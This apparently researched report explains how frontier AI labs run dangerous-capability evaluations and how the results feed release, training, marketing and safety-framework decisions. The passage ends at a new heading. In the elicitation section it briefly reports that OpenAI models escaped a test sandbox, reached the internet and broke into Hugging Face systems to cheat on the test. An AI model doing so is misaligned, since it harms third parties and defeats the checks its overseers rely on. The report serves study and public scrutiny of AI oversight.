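# Dangerous-capability results in release, scaling and marketing decisions, and the counting of safety staff

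## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and who uses the result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause severe harm, such as by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their major new models, usually before release. The tests most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could bring stronger models before anyone has prepared for them.

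The tests took on a formal role in 2023, when companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that also tests models. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

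### What the tests look like

The simplest tests are question sets. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, a multiple-choice virology exam that includes images. The model scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. Both figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Companies publish a system card with a model to report its abilities, test results and safeguards.

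Exams are quick to run, but someone who knows virology may still be unable to carry out a project. So testers also set long tasks in which the model works as an agent, planning, using tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two tasks that involve planning the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. The company also had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and they mostly found that the model saved them time, although it had more than doubled the experts' average on the exam. One chemist gave a 0, and nobody gave a 4.

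The most direct measurement compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. Testers call the difference in performance uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes two such trials. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage process. The results may differ because writing a protocol is different from doing bench work. The gap may also have narrowed since, because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's.

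Cybersecurity suits automatic testing because a computer can check whether an attack worked. ExploitBench, a set of hacking challenges, gives the model a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw. The model has to build a working attack that uses the flaw. The scoring has sixteen steps, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos 5.1 reached the last step in 222 of 410 attempts. On a similar test with flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded in 245 of 250.

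Research ability is harder to measure. In one internal test, Anthropic gives the model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date, and asks it to diagnose a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR had access to the model for ten working days, and Anthropic published its findings in the system card. METR judged the model especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and below expert level on tasks that require judgement. Anthropic has stopped running several older automated tests of research ability because recent models beat the best human results on them. It now gives most weight to its own researchers' experience of working with the model.

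The closer to dangerous a company thinks a model is, the more thoroughly it tests the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers themselves, describes a rough sequence. If a new model scores below one that the company already considers safe, comparing benchmark scores may be enough, which takes days. If it scores higher, testers look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence stops most would-be attackers, and check whether the model supplies it. This can take a couple of weeks. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they simulate a large part of the attack, which takes so many resources that the Forum doubts companies can do it for every model.

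### Elicitation, and what a model can do

Safety testers want to know the most a model can do, whereas product testers usually want to know what a typical customer will get. Attackers may have months with a released model, and they share tricks, so the company needs to know what the model can do when somebody works hard at it. Testers try to bring out the model's best performance with prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts, a process they call elicitation.

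In one version of ExploitBench, the testing software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the average rose from 11.80 steps to 12.61. Refusals are harder to deal with than early stopping. A model that declines dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test even if it has the relevant knowledge, so Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards for much of the biology work.

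There is no fixed rule for how much effort is enough. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what realistic attackers could manage and to allow for techniques discovered after release. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field, that testers can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. Even after thorough testing, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

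Grey and Segerie also separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. A capability test of hacking measures whether the model can break into a system on request. A propensity test, which many people call an alignment evaluation, measures what the model does by default when it has a choice. Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic's November model was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws and also less prone to leave its sandbox, the closed environment used for a test.

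Dangerous skills and unintended behavior can also compound each other. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal hacking test, models had escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as a case of both problems at once, since the models had the skill to do this and used it for something nobody intended.

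### Threat models and thresholds

Mythos 5.1 scored 98 per cent on the Firefox evaluation, using flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of the browser. The model attacked the JavaScript engine without the process sandbox and other defences that surround it in normal use. The score alone does not show how dangerous the model is, because that also depends on who has it, what they want to attack and what obstacles they face. A threat model describes who could do what harm, and by what steps.

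CSIS compares the ability to cause harm to a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and access. The harmful outcome becomes possible at a certain height, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone with no centrifuges, but it might save time for a state with a civilian nuclear industry, which already has most of the rungs.

Companies use threat models to set capability thresholds in advance. A threshold is the level of ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards or some other response. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include such thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and its "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google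 DeepMind defines its own threshold by the additional harm, at a severe scale, that people with low to medium resources could do with the model's help.

None of these thresholds is a test score, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores crosses them. Mythos 5.1's virology results passed most of the marks Anthropic had chosen, and the company treated the model as having crossed its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. For the upper threshold, which covers new weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on specialists who had worked with the model. They reported that it produced few original ideas, that its plans were overoptimistic, and that it made mistakes only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this threshold.

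A developer can change the threshold it compares results against. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give such actors significant help, but they do not meet the new wording.

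### One score and its readers

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model on 100 known flaws in common software. The model turns 62 of them into working attacks, compared with 35 for its predecessor.

The evaluation team, who design, run and interpret these tests, see the number first and read the logs to check whether it is valid. In four cases the model got in through a flaw other than the intended one, and in a dozen more it ran out of time. They throw out the four, allow more time, add better tools and a prompt to keep going, and run the whole set again, which gives a final count of 71.

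The team writes this up in an internal report for the colleagues who review methods and the executives who will decide. Those readers want to know whether the model has crossed the company's threshold for cyberattacks, and how sure the team is. So the team also reports that with the usual defences on, the model succeeded only 24 times, and a person still had to choose the target. The team judges that the model falls below the threshold, but by a smaller margin than last time.

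The company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Some developers separate the people who make this decision from the people who run the tests, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends to protect against project pressure. The decision-makers want to know what could go wrong once people outside the company have the model. In this example, they choose to release two versions, one for the public with a filter that blocks hacking requests, and one for vetted security firms without the filter. Anthropic did much the same in September. Claude Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, and on most interfaces an older model answers the requests that the filter catches.

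The heads of research and security use the internal report to make a scaling decision, which is whether to train a stronger model or to use the new one inside the company to speed up research. The head of security also wants to know whether thieves will now try to steal the model, and the head of research wants to know how soon the engineers can use it. If the team tested the old model as thoroughly as the new one, a rise from 35 to 71 in one generation suggests that the next model could cross the threshold, perhaps before the safeguards for it exist.

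The company then publishes the result in the model's system card, as a chart and two paragraphs of method. Outside researchers, regulators, journalists and rival companies read it to learn how the company reached its conclusion and to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, with the hacking results near the front and the scores for coding, legal and office work near the back. A result can also go into a broader document such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models together, by type of threat, including some it has not released.

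The launch post has room for one sentence. Customers want to know whether the model will do their work better than the last one, and at what price, so the marketing staff write that it doubles its predecessor's performance in cybersecurity and leave out the 24. A real launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that people could do serious damage with the model's hacking ability, claimed "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" for the restricted version, and gave the price. By November, cybersecurity had its own heading, between coding and science, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

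In the investor document, the score appears only as a phrase about technical leadership. Investors want to know whether the company is ahead, whether customers will pay for the lead, and whether a model this good at hacking could bring lawsuits or a ban. Anthropic may soon have many more investors reading such documents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding*, which covers the November launch, mentions that the company is reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and presents cybersecurity as one of the models' uses.

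All of these people relied on the same test run. The evaluation team set out to learn how dangerous the model was, and also learned how good it was at a job that customers pay for. Anyone who judges a company's commitment to safety by its safety headcount, the number of its staff who work on safety, has to decide whether to count a team whose result serves all these readers.

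## How does a result decide whether a model is released?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, staff use test results to argue in writing that a model is safe to release on certain terms, and executives or a committee decide whether the argument holds. Each company's safety framework sets out who writes the argument, what it has to show and what happens if it fails. Anthropic used to promise to hold a model back if the argument failed, but it has promised much less since February 2026.

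### Anthropic's rules in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) after the biosafety levels of laboratories. ASL-2, the baseline for every model the company then had, included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic detection of misuse, and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and attempts by criminal groups to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-4 would also protect the weights against states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

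A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it could substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4. The lower of two thresholds for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

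Testing began with a quick comparison between the new model and the last one Anthropic had tested in full. A new full assessment was due if scores on automated tests had risen as much as they would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or after six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning. Otherwise, the testers could stop there unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, wanted a full assessment.

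In a full assessment, staff mapped the likely ways of doing harm and tested the model on them. They had to show that a realistic attacker could not get useful help even from a version without safety training, and to forecast how much the model might improve by the next round of testing. They reported the results in a Capability Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, these two had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors.

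If staff could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as having crossed that threshold, so an inconclusive test led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic could then release the model once it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that ASL-4 was unnecessary.

These rules made it hard to release a model without safeguards, but they seldom ruled out a release. If the ASL-3 measures were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a faster substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or passing certain subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic would have to withdraw a model only if no substitute worked, which it expected to be rare. A dangerous result therefore mostly determined how much protection a release needed, and delayed the release if the company had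 not yet built that protection.

Hacking had no threshold, so a model could become far better at breaking into computers without triggering any of the steps above. Anthropic put hacking on a list of abilities to keep under review, and allowed itself to run the cyber tests before or after releasing a model.

### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that under earlier versions Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The stricter standards are now recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. The company argues that if one careful developer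 stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises much less in its own plan than it recommends for developers, so it could keep every promise and still fall short of what it considers safe. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses this threshold make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past its filters or steal the model. That would probably require security that can stop most hacking by leading states. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats.

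Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in a close race where one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

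The main document is now the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and in which it has to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Because a release may fall between two reports, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis, often in the system card, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Under the latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues critique it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what to deploy. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

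External review is required when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it approves the reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But much of what they review is already in use, so a critical review can come too late to delay a release, though it can still embarrass the company or influence its next decision.

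Review of the August 2026 Risk Report was slower still. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after seeing a private version of the report and much other confidential material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published text, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore know that an independent group broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but they cannot see most of its reasons.

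Five days after METR published, Anthropic decided that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both conclusions can be true because the threshold now covers the pace of research as well as the ability of a single model. It is hard to say which release, if any, a finding like the one in the filing should delay.

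### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development for any that reaches "Critical". The framework covers three areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A large gain in hacking ability can therefore trigger a formal requirement at OpenAI, while Anthropic has discretion over how to respond.

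Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and they also cover hacking. Its testers set an alert level below each one to leave time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Under the September 2025 framework, if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the model's general release.

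| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal specialists, with outside review in some cases | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them | Staff run the tests and write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | An "appropriate" corporate governance body |
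| Who can overrule | Board and Trust, but the policy requires their approval only if the case relies on rivals' risks | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee these decisions | The framework names nobody |

OpenAI has the clearest route for overruling a decision, since its framework expressly allows the board to reverse one. Google DeepMind's route is the vaguest, because outsiders cannot tell who sits on the body that judges a safety case. None of the three companies gives an outsider a veto. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

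### Delays and added safeguards

The frameworks describe what should happen, but past releases show whether a result changed the decision to release, only led to added safeguards, or became public after the company had already decided.

In February 2025, a controlled trial suggested that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies its models' most dangerous abilities, spent hours analyzing the data, according to Hvylya, a news site that credits an investigation by TIME magazine. They still could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held it back for ten days.

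The company then released it under ASL-2 and warned in the system card that the next model might well need ASL-3. The trial had delayed the release without changing its terms. The account of the delay comes from what staff later told TIME, so it is weaker evidence than a record made during the delay. It does describe a team with the authority to stop a launch while it was unsure, which no one could learn from a published score.

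The same model had also improved sharply at hacking. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that it solved about a third of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of security tasks, within five attempts, compared with about 5 per cent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. That result had no formal bearing on the release because there was no threshold for cyber capabilities.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 three months later, on 22 May 2025, with ASL-3 safeguards. In one trial that informed this decision, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping novices. It had not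 concluded that the model had crossed it, but the burden of proof in its policy did not require that. It released Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2.

Here the result led Anthropic to add safeguards but did not prevent a release. The evaluation distinguished between two models that the company was launching together, and the more dangerous one was released with filters against weapons requests and tighter security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect eight days before the launch, had also narrowed the security requirement by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the danger from novices came from large numbers of them getting past the filters, and that a single employee stealing the model would add little to it. That may well be right, but the change also meant that the company had less to prove when the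 model launched.

Later results led Anthropic to tighten its filters. In 2026, the company judged that Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. Anthropic had therefore aimed its older safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Because it can no longer say that its current models are well below that threshold, it has restricted a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. These restrictions also hinder legitimate biologists.

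When a model's release depends on safeguards, the release is safe only if the safeguards work. The Next Web, citing the August Risk Report, reported that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biology filters and the logging of flagged conversations for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic had left the vetting of these contractors to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat model. The evaluation had correctly indicated that the models needed filters, but the configuration error removed them for these contractors.

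In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like the one on Opus 4 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and launched it with the safeguards that threshold requires, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Test results mattered more in the release of gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI planned to publish the models' weights for anyone to download and modify, so it could not add a filter later or take the models back. It postponed the launch to do more safety testing. Its researchers then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. Even this version stayed below the "High" threshold, and the researchers wrote that the results contributed to the decision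 to release. A worse result could have stopped the release, because OpenAI would have had difficulty reducing the risk with safeguards.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental version in late March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, so the public saw the evidence only after the decision. Google said it had tested the model before launch, but outsiders could not check at the time whether the findings had affected the decision, and they could not tell from the later card either. Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind in general, and there is no known equivalent of the hotel-room story.

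### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general release. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on Firefox, it turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks 181 times. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done this twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

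This decision is the clearest example here of a test result changing a release. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's thresholds that month covered biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. The policy would therefore have let Anthropic sell the model to anyone, even if the model had scored perfectly on every cyber test.

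In its change notes for version 3.1 of the policy, dated 2 April, Anthropic had already clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The executives used that freedom to hold back Mythos Preview, though the same rules would have allowed them to release it.

Version 3.4, adopted three months later, still has no cyber threshold. By then Anthropic had moved towards releasing such models with filters, as it did with the Fable and Mythos pairs. Whether everyone got access now depended on how well the filters worked, and in November the company decided that they did not work well enough.

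### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and tied its end to better filters against misuse. The pause came three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 went on general release, and it applies only to new models.

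Some coverage confused a delay in training with a separate pause on release. The summary published with *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the six weeks apply to training, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted that delay. The release pause has no fixed length.

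This case is harder to classify than the others because capability testing contributed to the decision, but no single score caused it. Anthropic judged its existing safeguards inadequate for models at the level it had already reached or soon would. It did not cite a new capability result that made the next model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic may also have had other motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

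The pause, like the decision on Mythos Preview, went beyond the written policy. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company has set no public test that its filters must pass before releases resume, and the executives who began the pause can end it.

### Do the frameworks bind anyone?

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The institute wanted companies to replace general statements with safeguards that have clear triggers and realistic thresholds. On this view, a framework that leaves the threshold to the company's judgement cannot constrain a release,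 because the company can always decide that its model is below the threshold.

Anthropic's position on thresholds comes from experience with its first policy, which in 2023 relied on tests specified in advance and a new round every three months. It dropped the fixed tests in 2024 because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because the most accurate tests kept changing. The three-month cycle had also led to rushed work. Anthropic reported that one round finished three days late and that some evaluations left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A strict rule based on those results would have relied on poor measurements.

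The case for judgement has since grown stronger, because models now pass most of the automated tests. But when Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Between April and July it revised the wording of the AI research threshold twice and that of the threshold for new weapons once. It gave a reason for each change and conceded that the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a threshold does not much constrain a developer that both interprets it and can rewrite it.

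Thresholds are vague because capabilities are hard to measure, but that difficulty does not explain why so little has to happen when a model crosses one. A company could judge the crossing by expert opinion, have an outside reviewer check that opinion before launch, and still promise to hold the model until certain safeguards were in place. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 came close to this, but without the outside reviewer. The company gave up the promise because of competition. That argument has some force, since a developer that stops alone may only lose customers to a less careful one, but it supports binding all developers at once. Amodei now argues for this himself. Ortutay reports that he wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

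## How does a result affect decisions to train and use stronger models?

A model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as training produces them, and staff can use the model to build its successor. The early safety frameworks therefore made training, as well as release, depend on test results. Competition has since led developers to loosen most of those conditions.

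### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training as well as release if its safeguards were not ready. To keep testing in step with training, it also promised a new round of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power), even in the middle of a training run.

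Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company did not yet have, the company could not train another model of equal or greater ability. Staff had to monitor any new model during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and stop the run if the new model became as capable as the earlier one. There is no public record of Anthropic stopping a run under this rule.

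The commitment always had an exception based on competitors' actions, and the second version widened it. GovAI notes that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version dropped the emergency requirement and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

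Version 3.0 dropped the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic cited the danger of falling behind less careful rivals and gave two other reasons. The first was that the strictest requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. RAND, a research institute that has defined security levels for model weights, describes its highest level as "currently not possible". The second was that the tests had turned out more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but stronger models had arrived by the time it ended. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that such uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

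GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the change. They argue that a pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal of danger, and might have pushed governments to act. They don't expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead. They are also unsure whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it has retained.

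They came to accept the change because the alternatives looked worse. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a motive to understate the risk it was adding. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. This argument defends Anthropic's honesty well, but the change still moved the burden of proof. Under the old policy, the company started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and adds more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

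### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated a model's remaining risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed further development only of models rated high or below. The April 2025 version still requires staff to halt development of a model that reaches "Critical" until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards. That is a firmer promise about training than Anthropic now makes, although OpenAI can relax it if a rival is less careful.

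Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if a model reached an alert level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company called for a response plan instead, and added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version is stricter in one respect, extending the safety case to large-scale use inside Google for models that can automate AI research.

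In its framework of February 2025, which it has since revised, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise did not apply if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. The framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but had no threshold for automated research.

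None of these three companies has publicly reported stopping a training run because of a dangerous-capability evaluation either. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including many at these three, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

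### Tests of automated research

A biology result mainly affects release, because the company fears what outsiders will do with the model. But the company itself is the most important user of a model's research ability. A high score on research ability is a warning under the safety framework, but it also suggests that the model could speed up the company's own work and that the next model may be worth its cost. The frameworks document only the score's use as a warning.

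| Framework | Threshold for automated research | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Apply ASL-3 security and write a case that it has dealt with the risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Pursue its published safety goals, and delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all rivals at this level can already show that they are safe |
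| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A model outdoes human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until it has worked out safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Write a safety case before general release or large-scale internal use |

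Anthropic's threshold used to describe what a model could do and now describes a rate of progress. In February 2026, the company changed the threshold from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work to one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July version. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

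No single test can show how much AI is speeding up the improvement of AI models. Investigators have to measure how fast models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and work out how much of the difference AI explains. METR spent 11 weeks on this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

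The figure of two depends on the method used. Analysing the benchmarks differently gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The threshold lies within that range, so reasonable methods can put Anthropic on either side of it. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI does best.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that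 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion a few days later, though it still judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold. Under the 2023 policy, crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause. By November 2026, doing so mainly obliged the company to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans that Anthropic describes as non-binding.

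Doubling the pace of research falls far short of automating it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, gives an early answer of "no", based on a test called InnovationEval. Both findings can be right, since engineers may work far faster with a model that could not replace them.

### Using new models inside the company

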